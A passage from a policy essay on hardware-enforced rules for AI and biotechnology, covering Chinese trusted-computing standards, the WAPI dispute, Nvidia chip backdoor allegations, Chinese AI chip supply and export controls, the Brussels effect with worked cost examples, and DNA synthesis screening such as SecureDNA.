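*Dual system trusted terminal computing architecture based on TPCM RoT* describes a design that follows a 2021 Chinese national standard. A trusted platform control module (TPCM) powers on first and controls when the processor receives power. Huawei puts this module in its servers' management controller, a small separate computer that handles power and starts before everything else. A dedicated trusted cryptography module (TCM) chip supplies the cryptography.

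The two systems also differ in who holds the root of trust. The maker of a TPM typically installs a key in it and signs a certificate for that key, and makers in several countries sell TPMs. *Trusted Platform Control Module*, from the documentation of the Chinese operating system project openEuler, emphasises "self-controlled" algorithms and control chips. So Chinese companies and regulators can design and approve the whole chain without relying on a foreign supplier.

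A proof-checking mandate would need something closer to the Chinese control module than to the TPM, because a chip that only records a forbidden action doesn't prevent it. Like the control module, Google's Titan security chip checks a server's first software before letting the processor start. But the control module only checks whether software matches an approved version, and doesn't check a proof of what the software will do.

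### The WAPI dispute

China had already tried to impose its own encryption standard, WAPI, through rules issued in May 2003 that would make it compulsory for wireless equipment sold in the country. The security problem was real, since researchers had shown in 2001 how to break the encryption in the first version of Wi-Fi.

The terms made foreign companies suspicious. Cromer explains in *China's WAPI Policy* that anyone could read the Wi-Fi specification for free, while a foreign firm could get WAPI only through one of about two dozen Chinese companies the government had chosen. Some of those companies were potential competitors, and they could charge high prices or demand the foreign firm's technology in return. The government could have avoided this by issuing the licences itself on equal terms.

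*Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins, 2004), by an American industry lobbyist, gives a timeline of the policy's postponement. China first moved the deadline from December 2003 to June 2004. Intel announced in March that it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China, and three members of the US cabinet sent a joint letter of protest. On 21 April 2004, Vice Premier Wu Yi announced that China would delay the mandate indefinitely.

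China then asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt WAPI as a world standard. Members voted on WAPI and the improved Wi-Fi standard, 802.11i, separately in March 2006. According to InformationWeek, 22% supported WAPI and 86% supported 802.11i. Some objected that China had developed WAPI behind closed doors and had not disclosed its security algorithms. The Chinese delegation walked out of a 2005 meeting in Frankfurt, according to Government Technology, and out of a meeting in Prague after the vote, according to *WAPI Standards War to Reach Washington (Again)*.

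WAPI survived in a smaller role. From 2009, Chinese regulators allowed Wi-Fi on mobile phones if the phones also supported WAPI, and Apple and other makers added WAPI. The requirement was a small burden for them because a phone can support both standards and use whichever one the local network has.

Intel's threat worked because Chinese computer makers depended on foreign wireless chips. A similar threat from Nvidia would have less effect today, when the Chinese government is rejecting many of Nvidia's chips.

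Trade law might not settle such a dispute either. Cromer argues that the WAPI mandate broke World Trade Organization rules, which generally require a country to base technical regulations on an existing international standard if it would serve the country's legitimate aims. No international standard exists for proof-checking devices, so for now this argument would not apply to a Chinese national standard for them.

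### Algorithms that both sides accept

Since then, Chinese and international cryptography standards have moved closer together. TPM 2.0, the current international version, supports the Chinese algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4, so a manufacturer can build a TPM for the Chinese market that still follows the international design. A 2021 internet specification describes how to use the same algorithms in TLS 1.3, which protects traffic between browsers and websites.

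Agreement was easier here because the algorithms are public. American experts can study SM3 for weaknesses without China's permission. A finished chip is much harder to study because it contains billions of transistors, and a hidden circuit might need only a few thousand.

### The H20 summons

Chinese officials have reason to worry about hidden functions in foreign hardware. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, showed that the agency had intercepted American network equipment on its way to foreign buyers and planted spying tools in it. A backdoor in an AI chip could leak data, and a kill switch could shut down data centres during a war.

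On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' proposals for location tracking on exported chips. According to TRT World, it also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

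Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). The regulator's statement does not directly contradict this, because a technology can be mature without being in the H20. But Nvidia's denial is poor evidence for a buyer who suspects that the US government could order the company to lie.

Nvidia went further in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that GPUs should never have kill switches because hospitals, air-traffic systems and cars depend on GPUs. A proof-checking GPU would also reject some jobs, but it would apply a fixed public rule by itself rather than follow a remote command from Washington. The difference shrinks if a foreign authority can update the rule, because an update that made the GPU reject every proof would be a kill switch.

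The United States also distrusts Chinese hardware. Stan (2026), in *US is drafting a ban on Chinese devices in data centres*, reports that the Trump administration was drafting a ban on Chinese-made devices in American data centres in August 2026.

### Beijing's limits on foreign chips

China has acted on its suspicions through purchasing rules. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) reports guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. In June 2026 officials were drafting a five-year plan to spend about $295 billion on a national network of data centres, with 80% of the technology coming from Chinese suppliers (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*).

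Private companies faced limits too, even after the United States began to license sales of Nvidia's H200. The US government had approved ten Chinese buyers by May 2026, but in July a US commerce official told Congress that "very few" of the chips had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). That month the Chinese government was preparing to allow limited purchases, which analysts saw as temporary relief for companies short of chips to train AI models (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*).

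The first H200 deliveries came in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), most of each buyer's allowance, up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese companies would have to use those chips remotely, a kind of access the US has since begun to restrict.

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, before it stopped these shipments (The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

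These numbers are hard to reconcile. If an H200 costs $25,000, then $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 of them. Either Nvidia had not counted most of the Hong Kong stockpile in that quarter's sales, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

China still buys some foreign chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are weak enough to comply with US export rules and worth over $35 billion at list price. Officials wanted companies to keep H200s for training and to use more Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model). AsiaOne also reports that by late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times its price a year earlier.

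### How many AI chips China can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will produce an estimated 5.9 million chips in 2026.

The gap in computing power is far wider, because Nvidia's chips are much faster. Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output equals 880,000 H100s in computing power and Nvidia's equals 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much. In practice, Huawei's chips probably perform below these figures, because their software is less mature.

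The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before US controls tightened in December 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains this year, and divides its 2026 production as follows:

| Chip | Estimated units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably made in China |
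| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the Huawei chips depend on foreign memory, and only 16% use Chinese HBM. If an outside power cut off smuggling, Huawei would make fewer chips but could continue production.

Processor supply is also a problem. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, can fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. SMIC also takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, while TSMC takes about three months for similar chips, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. Even so, the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC's advanced production lines could make tens of millions of Ascend processor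 dies a year if they made nothing else, which is consistent with memory being the tighter limit for now.

Chinese companies want more computing power than they can get, and the gap is widening, according to TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry*. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of Epoch AI's estimate for this year's production.

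This shortage limits exports. Huawei is exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt as part of a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad. There seems to be no reliable public count of the Ascend chips it has sold there. Sales are probably small, since Chinese customers would have bought any chips that Huawei exported. Beijing could still send a few thousand to a friendly government for political reasons, and that might be enough for a data centre outside the reach of a mandate.

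### Whether US controls slow China or help Huawei

Supporters of the controls can point to the shortage of memory and lithography machines. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete the run and went back to Nvidia's chips. Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia's chips, and use Chinese chips more for inference than for training.

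Critics reply that the controls give Huawei customers it could not otherwise have won. When a company has to run its models on Ascends, its engineers find faults in Huawei's software, and Huawei can fix them for everyone. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually improve Ascends faster than their published specifications suggest, although the process has barely begun. Huawei is gaining market share in China. Jensen Huang said in the spring that Nvidia's share there had fallen to zero, and Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that Ascends outsold Nvidia's chips there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, should also expand its share.

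China's response to the H200 weakens the critics' case. When the United States offered better chips, the Chinese government limited purchases to protect its own industry, so easier sales might not have kept Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. But years of American restrictions may be why it now distrusts the offer, and nobody can observe how it would have acted without them.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating different controls as one policy. A ban on finished GPUs increases demand for Huawei's Ascend chips, while a ban on memory and lithography machines limits how many Huawei can make. The second ban looks more useful for slowing a rival supplier, and there is stronger evidence that it works.

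A hardware mandate could fail even if Huawei stays behind Nvidia. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be at most about 18% of the output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, but between half and four-fifths of Nvidia's output this year. If computers of today's size can cause a catastrophe, bigger ones in other countries would do little to reduce the danger.

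### China's proposed export controls

China is also starting to restrict exports of its own AI technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including some technology for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one stated aim is to prevent misuse, such as systems that write and modify malicious software without human help.

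China's draft export controls would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data and from agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. The draft also covers design technology for AI chips with stacked or closely packed components.

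A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers overseas, but foreign customers could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. These exceptions protect Chinese companies' foreign business. The list covers technology and know-how, so it would not by itself stop Huawei from selling finished chips to a country without a mandate.

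Public consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters must register certain transfers until the final rules arrive. The proposal makes it harder to assume that China would reject every international control on AI. In September, China also set up a dialogue with the United States and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. A Chinese proof-checking standard is conceivable, and if one were created, other states would have to decide whether to accept its certificates.

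### What mutual recognition would require

Suppose adopting states certify devices against rule A, while China certifies them against rule B. An adopting state can safely accept a Chinese certificate only if A allows every action that B allows. The same condition applies in reverse when China accepts an adopting state's certificate. Full mutual recognition therefore requires the two rules to allow exactly the same actions.

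Two governments are unlikely to write identical rules, but their rules, A and B, might both imply a common core, C. If A forbids drones to collide with aircraft or to drop anything, and China's rule B forbids only collisions, then C can be the ban on collisions. A state that adopts A could accept a Chinese drone as meeting the collision ban and require a separate check on what it drops. If both rules are written in formal languages, the claim that B implies C is a theorem, and each side can check the proof with its own software. People would still have to agree beforehand that "collision" means the same thing in both languages and that both use an adequate model of how drones fly.

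Each side would also need to read the other's checker. That would be practical if the checker were only a few hundred lines of code, but impossible if it were kept secret, a concern ISO's members had about WAPI. Installing both checkers on each device, as phones carry both wireless standards, wouldn't avoid the problem. If the device accepted either proof, it would allow everything that either rule allows. Requiring both proofs would make it safe under both rules, but would give each government a veto over what the other's citizens can do.

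Recognizing each other's hardware would be harder, because each side would have to let the other's inspectors open its chips and count its factories' keys. A jointly designed security chip might leave less to inspect, but someone would still have to confirm that factories installed it properly.

The closest existing model is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which about 30 countries accept one another's security certificates for computer products. China is not a member. Even among the members, which are mostly friendly countries, automatic recognition generally covers only the more basic levels of testing.

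The two sides would also have to agree on who may change a rule or reject a key. Neither China nor the United States is likely to let the other's officials disable chips on its territory. Each could instead keep the right to stop accepting the other's certificates for imports and online services, which would not let it shut down chips inside the other country.

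## Large markets as leverage: when one jurisdiction's device rules spread

A government that can't persuade other states to adopt its rule may still spread it through trade. If its market is big enough, foreign manufacturers will change their products to keep selling there. Some will then sell the changed product everywhere, because making two versions would cost more. This is market-size leverage, and port states used a form of it on tanker owners. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the European form in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), which described how EU rules had become part of markets around the world without treaties or other governments' cooperation. The EU's carbon border charge works differently, because an importer can pay it and leave the product unchanged.

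### Bradford's five conditions

In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, set out five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet together:

1. **Market size.** It has a large and fairly uniform consumer market that global companies can't afford to lose.
2. **Regulatory capacity.** Its institutions can write detailed rules and enforce them.
3. **Strict rules.** It is willing to demand more than other jurisdictions do. A laxer rule changes nothing, because companies already exceed it.
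4. **Targets that can't easily move.** Consumers stay where they are, so a company has to follow the rules of the place where they live. Capital can leave for another country.
5. **Production that is costly to split.** Companies find it better to have one standard than to use laxer rules where they can.

The fifth condition best explains why some rules spread and others don't. Companies may keep one standard for legal reasons, as with a global merger, which they can't complete in one country and abandon in another. The reason may also be technical, when engineers can't easily separate the versions, or economic, when large production runs are much cheaper. Some companies that could split their products keep one standard for their reputation.

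So far this describes companies that choose to follow a foreign rule, which Bradford calls the de facto Brussels effect. In the de jure form, other governments copy the rule into their own law. The first can lead to the second, since a company that already complies may lobby its own government to impose the same cost on its local rivals. But each needs its own evidence, because a Chinese law that resembles a European one does not prove that any factory changed its exports. The difference also matters for safety, because a company that complies voluntarily can stop whenever the costs change, while a copied law also binds firms that never export.

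Bradford also argues that where the conditions hold, two equal powers won't end up with rival standards, because the stricter one prevails. This is true only if a product that satisfies the stricter rule also satisfies the other one. An AI chip that reports its location might satisfy a future American law but be what China's internet regulator objects to.

### When a company makes two versions

Suppose a company sells 10 million devices a year, 4 million of them in a state that requires a safety part. It can put the part in every device, or spend $100 million a year to run a second product line without the part for the other 6 million.

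| Cost of the part | One certified design | Two product lines | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 10 million × $20 = $200 million | 4 million × $20 + $100 million = $180 million | Two lines |
| $15 | 10 million × $15 = $150 million | 4 million × $15 + $100 million = $160 million | One design |

The 4 million devices need the part either way, so the decision depends on the other 6 million. At $20 a unit, one certified design adds $120 million to the cost of devices sold abroad. That is more than the $100 million for a second line, so the company splits. At $15 it adds only $90 million, and foreign customers get the safety part although their governments never asked for it. In general, if the part costs s, the company sells U units outside the adopting market and a second line costs F, it makes one design when

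s × U < F.

With these numbers, the company is indifferent between one design and two when the part costs about $16.67 a unit. If a second state that buys 2 million devices also adopted the rule, U would fall to 4 million. Even the $20 part would then add only $80 million abroad, so the company would make one design. Like the trade penalty in the earlier model of treaties, the incentive to make one design grows as more states adopt the rule.

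The company also has to decide whether to stay in the adopting market. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, put this decision first in their version of Bradford's theory, though they note that companies make both decisions together. With the $20 part, the cheapest way to stay costs $180 million, or $45 for each of the 4 million devices sold there. A company that earned less than that on each device would do better to leave.

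The table assumes that foreign buyers don't mind the part. Suppose the company earns $50 a unit before paying for the $15 part, and one in twenty foreign buyers goes to a competitor to avoid it. Selling one design everywhere would earn 5.7 million × $35 = $199.5 million abroad, while running two lines would earn 6 million × $50 − $100 million = $200 million. Losing 5% of foreign sales is therefore just enough to make two lines more profitable. Few people would refuse a phone because of its solder, but a proof checker rejects jobs, and some customers would pay to avoid that.

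### Lead-free solder and the common charger

Since July 2006, the EU has limited lead, mercury, cadmium and three other substances in electronics. In most products, lead may make up no more than 0.1% of any single material. This rules out traditional solder, which is more than a third lead.

Most consumer electronics did end up as one global product. Lead-free solder typically melts at about 217 °C, compared with 183 °C for the old kind, so factories needed different settings and parts that could survive more heat. Component makers supply the same parts to many factories and had little reason to keep making two versions of each. Even military and aerospace manufacturers, which were outside the rule and didn't want the change, had trouble finding parts with leaded finishes once the commercial market had switched. The European rule wasn't the only cause, because several Japanese manufacturers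 had started to give up lead before the limits took effect.

Governments also copied the rule. Siegmann and Anderljung list it among the EU laws that served as models for Chinese laws, although China's first version, in 2007, relied mainly on labels and disclosure.

The EU's common charger rule is a simpler case. Since 28 December 2024, the EU has required new phones, tablets, headphones and many other small devices sold there to have a USB-C port if they charge by cable. Laptops followed in April 2026. Apple, the main holdout among phone makers, switched new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in September 2023. It could have kept its own connector in other countries, but it would then have needed separate cables and accessories for them. Apple already used USB-C on its laptops and most of its tablets, so the law may only have brought the change forward.

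When the rule's deadline arrived, Apple withdrew iPhones with the old port from EU shops but kept selling them elsewhere for several more weeks. It also makes iPhones with different SIM card arrangements for the United States and mainland China, so it can vary its hardware by country when it has a reason to.

### Cars that left Europe

UN Regulation 155 requires cars, vans, trucks and other vehicles with electronic controls to be protected against hackers. A UN body wrote it, but it is law only where governments apply it. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, with later dates for vehicles made in small numbers, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

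Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), approval has two stages. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for how it manages cyber risks to each type of vehicle from development until the last one is off the road. An approval authority then examines the documents for a particular type and tests a vehicle to confirm that the protections are in place. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not assessed the risks thoroughly or has left the vehicle unprotected against them. Authorities must also share their assessment methods before granting a first approval, so that their counterparts in other countries can comment. Certifiers of proof checkers would need a similar arrangement.

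Hogg (2024), in *Volkswagen and Porsche are killing old models*, reports that manufacturers dropped some older models from Europe because redesigning them would have cost too much. The regulation therefore did not produce one global version of these cars. Press reports widely named nine affected models. S&P Global Mobility checked them with its production forecasters in July 2024 and confirmed five: the Porsche Boxster, Cayman and petrol Macan, and the Audi R8 and TT. It did not confirm the Volkswagen Up and Transporter, which Hogg also lists.

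Porsche chose to withdraw its old petrol Macan from the EU and keep selling it in most other markets. It reported delivering 38,961 petrol Macans in 2025. One of the biggest of those other markets, the United States, does not officially recognise UN vehicle approvals, according to Automotive World. Porsche's deliveries fell that year by 16% in Germany and 13% in the rest of Europe, which the company partly blamed on shortages of petrol models caused by the cybersecurity rules.

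S&P Global Mobility estimated that adapting an old model could easily cost more than $1 million, even for a small car with few features. That figure alone can't explain Porsche's decision. A spokesperson quoted in The Gentleman Racer's *Porsche Phasing Out Macan & 718 Boxster/Cayman* (2024) said that the EU accounted for a third of Macan sales. If the 38,961 cars are the other two-thirds, the EU might have bought about 19,500 more, and $1 million would add only $51 to the cost of each. Either the real cost for a complex Porsche was many times higher, or the company saw little point in redesigning a petrol car that it was due to stop making in 2026 and replace with an electric one.

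A few fast versions of the Cayman and Boxster were exempt from the withdrawal because Porsche made them in such small numbers, according to BusinessLIVE's *Cybersecurity laws kill some petrol Porsche models in EU* (2024). A similar exemption for DNA synthesizers would be much riskier, because one machine could be enough to cause serious harm.

New cars are more likely to follow one standard. S&P Global Mobility says the main chips in newer designs come with security functions that comply with the regulation, so a manufacturer would save little by removing them for other markets. The engineering makes this a reasonable inference, but there is less direct evidence for it than for the withdrawals.

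China's own mandatory standard for vehicle cybersecurity took effect on 1 January 2026. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity* that the UN regulation influenced the Chinese standard, but warns carmakers to expect technical differences. A car approved in Germany may therefore need further changes before it can be sold in Shanghai.

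### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has since extended security requirements to nearly all connected hardware and software. Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the dates on which the law takes effect:

- **10 December 2024:** the Act entered into force.
- **11 June 2026:** the rules for setting up independent assessment bodies began to apply.
- **11 September 2026:** manufacturers had to start reporting security flaws that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe incidents.
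- **11 December 2027:** the remaining rules will apply.

From that last date, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026), products must reach the market without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. Manufacturers must provide free security updates, in most cases for at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most manufacturers will assess their own products, while independent bodies will check riskier ones, such as firewalls and smart cards. Self-assessment would be a poor basis for a proof-checking mandate, since a maker of unguarded machines could falsely declare that the machines had the checker.

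It is too early to say whether the Act will lead to global products, because its main requirements don't apply yet. Some of its duties will probably spread further than others. Once a company has written a security update for Europeans, sending it to everyone else costs very little. But reporting a hacked baby monitor to European authorities helps a customer in Brazil only if it leads to a repair that the company also offers there.

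The technical standards are also unfinished. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. They cover products including microprocessors, which take years to design, so a chip company that waits for the detailed standard may have to change a product already close to manufacture.

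### A forecast for AI and what followed

In August 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung applied the theory to the EU's draft AI Act. They tentatively predicted that companies would offer some compliant products outside Europe and that other governments would copy parts of the Act.

Their forecast was strongest for "high-risk" systems, which the draft subjected to extra checks before sale. They cited estimates that these made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market and that the rules would add 6–10% to the cost of developing them, though another study put the extra cost at up to 17%. They thought global compliance was especially likely for medical devices and some software for managing workers, because multinational companies sell these in many countries. They thought it was less likely for credit scoring and many government systems, whose markets are more regional.

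The forecast for high-risk systems remains largely untested because companies don't yet have to meet most of the requirements in Europe, so there is little evidence of whether they would extend them worldwide. The Act became law in 2024, and most high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

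The delay also weakens the case for expecting them to do so. Siegmann and Anderljung's argument relied partly on the EU acting early and being able to write rules that companies could follow. A company that redesigned its product for August 2026 has paid for compliance well before its slower competitors. More companies may now wait to see whether the EU keeps its next deadline.

Other parts of the forecast have been more accurate. Siegmann and Anderljung anticipated that lawmakers might add requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build other products. The final Act included such requirements, which took effect in August 2025. South Korea's AI law, in effect since January 2026, also puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems. The similarity suggests European influence, although governments worried about the same uses of AI could write similar rules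 independently.

Companies have also withheld AI products from Europe. In 2024 Meta declined to offer European customers new models that handle images as well as text, blaming unpredictable regulation. It was referring to European rules in general, including those on personal data, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the AI Act. But it does show that a company may decide access to a large market isn't worth the burden of complying with its rules.

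### A checker with a regional switch

Companies can often confine the effects of a software rule to one region at little cost. Since March 2024, Apple has let iPhone users in the EU install apps from rival app stores because of a European competition law. Most users elsewhere did not get that option, even on the same model of phone. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected much of that law to have little effect on products outside Europe.

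The same could happen to a proof checker that a manufacturer can turn off with a setting. In the earlier example, a second product line cost $100 million. If a regional switch costs $1 million to write and maintain, the company will use it whenever the checker costs more than about 17 cents for each of the 6 million foreign devices. Almost any real checker would exceed that amount, since the company could lose money from slower operation, refused jobs and lost customers. The switch would also weaken protection at home, because an owner in the adopting state could import a device with the checker turned off or make a local one behave as if it were abroad.

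Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for a change that developers must make near the start of a product's design. Early forks are expensive because the two versions need separate engineering and testing. A checker built into the silicon would require an early fork if the processor couldn't start without it. A checker that is merely on the chip might not, because manufacturers can often disable part of a finished chip permanently by blowing tiny fuses, which lets them sell the same design as two products.

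Even an early fork may be affordable for AI chips. Suppose a GPU sells for $30,000 and the checker slows it by 1%, a loss that buyers value at $300. If the company sells a million of them in non-adopting states, leaving out the checker is worth $300 million, three times the cost of the second line in the example. Nvidia already made the H20 for a single market. A cheap drone is a better candidate for one global design, because the checker might cost each buyer only a few dollars.

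GPUs also fit Bradford's fourth condition badly. French consumers will not move abroad to avoid a rule on phone chargers, but a French company can avoid a GPU mandate by renting GPUs in a country without one. The adopting state's market then shrinks, so chipmakers have less reason to build for it.

### Firms with nothing to sell there

A company that sells nothing in the adopting market never has to choose between using one design everywhere and making a separate one for that market. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of metal producers that sell only in their own countries and showed no Brussels effect. Huawei is in a similar position with its AI chips, since nearly all their buyers are Chinese. A European or American mandate would not require Huawei to add a checker to any chip it sells in China.

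Such companies may even gain from the mandate. If Nvidia put a checker in every GPU, Huawei could offer customers in third countries GPUs without one, and Nvidia might then make a version without the checker to win them back. A large market would have the most leverage over a device whose main manufacturers all needed to sell there, and the least over one that a state outside the mandate could both make and buy.

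## DNA synthesizers: safety screening when some suppliers need not screen

Suppliers not covered by any screening mandate already have a large share of the market for made-to-order DNA. A customer sends a company a DNA sequence, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Some laboratories make short strands themselves on a benchtop synthesizer. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), about 200 companies worldwide sell DNA long enough to contain a whole gene. A third of them are in China, which has no law requiring them to check what they make.

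Many DNA suppliers screen orders without being required to. They compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and refuse some orders. This makes DNA screening the closest existing analogue to a proof-checking device.

### Checking the order and the customer

Software first searches the order for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent guidance from several governments and industry bodies agrees that suppliers should verify every customer's identity. If the order contains a sequence of concern, they should also verify that the customer is a legitimate user with a legitimate purpose.

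A clean result means only that the order doesn't resemble anything in the database, which is much weaker than a proof that the DNA is harmless. Nobody knows how to write such a proof. Screening is closer to Omohundro's fallback, a synthesizer that checks for an approved authority's signature, and people have already built machines that do this. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) describes a version for laboratories with no internet connection. A central server screens the order and issues a digital certificate for that exact sequence. Somebody carries the certificate into the laboratory on a hardware token, and the machine makes only what the certificate permits.

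### SecureDNA

SecureDNA is a free screening system that researchers in the United States, Europe and China designed together. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, set out to keep two things secret. A customer's sequence may be a valuable trade secret, and a database of hazards could help the people it is meant to stop. The system therefore compares the two without either side seeing the other's data:

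1. The supplier's software cuts the order into overlapping pieces, the shortest of them 30 base pairs (DNA letters) long. An order of 100 letters contains 71 such pieces.
2. It disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to a group of key servers, which apply a secret key and return it.
3. The software removes the random number, which leaves a coded fingerprint of the piece.
4. A database compares the fingerprint with those of known hazards, made with the same key. It returns an acceptance, an alert or a denial, with a signed and dated record of the check.

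One standard way to disguise a piece is to raise it to a random power. The supplier turns the piece into a number h, picks a random r, and sends h^r to the key servers. They raise this to their secret power k and return h^(rk). The supplier then undoes r to get h^k. In the arithmetic used in cryptography, nobody can feasibly work out r or k from these results, so h stays hidden from the key servers and k from the supplier. SecureDNA also splits k among several servers. In the paper's example, any three of five can do the calculation together, but two cannot work out anything about k.

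The team tested the system on 67 million base pairs that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made for real customers. More than 99% of the sequences passed. The system denied 0.41% of the genes, all closely related to the hazards they matched, so there were no random false alarms. It also found no matches in about six million base pairs of DNA made to store computer data, where any match would have been a coincidence because that DNA has no biological purpose. This test didn't measure missed hazards, which the team tested separately with sequences from government control lists.

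A laboratory that works on a dangerous virus needs some of the DNA that the system blocks. Its biosafety officer can sign an exemption for named organisms. The officer's authority comes from a national biosafety body, which gets its own from the SecureDNA Foundation in Switzerland. The process is quick for honest researchers, but a lax national body could approve laboratories it should refuse, much as Ghana's officials certified diamonds they should have questioned.

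Baum and colleagues concede that no software can restrict a synthesizer whose hardware works without it. Governments have to mandate hardware that requires the software, and most don't.

### Who has to screen in 2026

| Jurisdiction | Position on 5 December 2026 | Who it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Funding condition, fully in force from October 2027 | Federally funded life scientists, who must buy from approved suppliers |
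| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, with adoption expected in 2027 | No EU-wide duty yet, but later every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| New Zealand | A bill, stalled by a dispute over genetic modification | Nobody yet |
| China and India | No national screening rule | Nobody |

Most of the foreign entries come from Mehta and Hopkins (2026), *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. The EU's proposal has the strongest penalty, a fine of up to 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue, and would also require screening functions in benchtop machines. China's Biosecurity Law requires government departments to watch for people acquiring or making materials that terrorists could use. It doesn't require suppliers to screen, though ChinaTalk interprets this provision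 as a possible basis for screening rules.

The American policy dates from 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that approved suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (single DNA letters) through a screener verified by NIST, a federal standards agency. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

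The policy doesn't cover private buyers. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy also leaves out machines already in use. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins quoted in 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), points out that the government encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but doesn't require them to.

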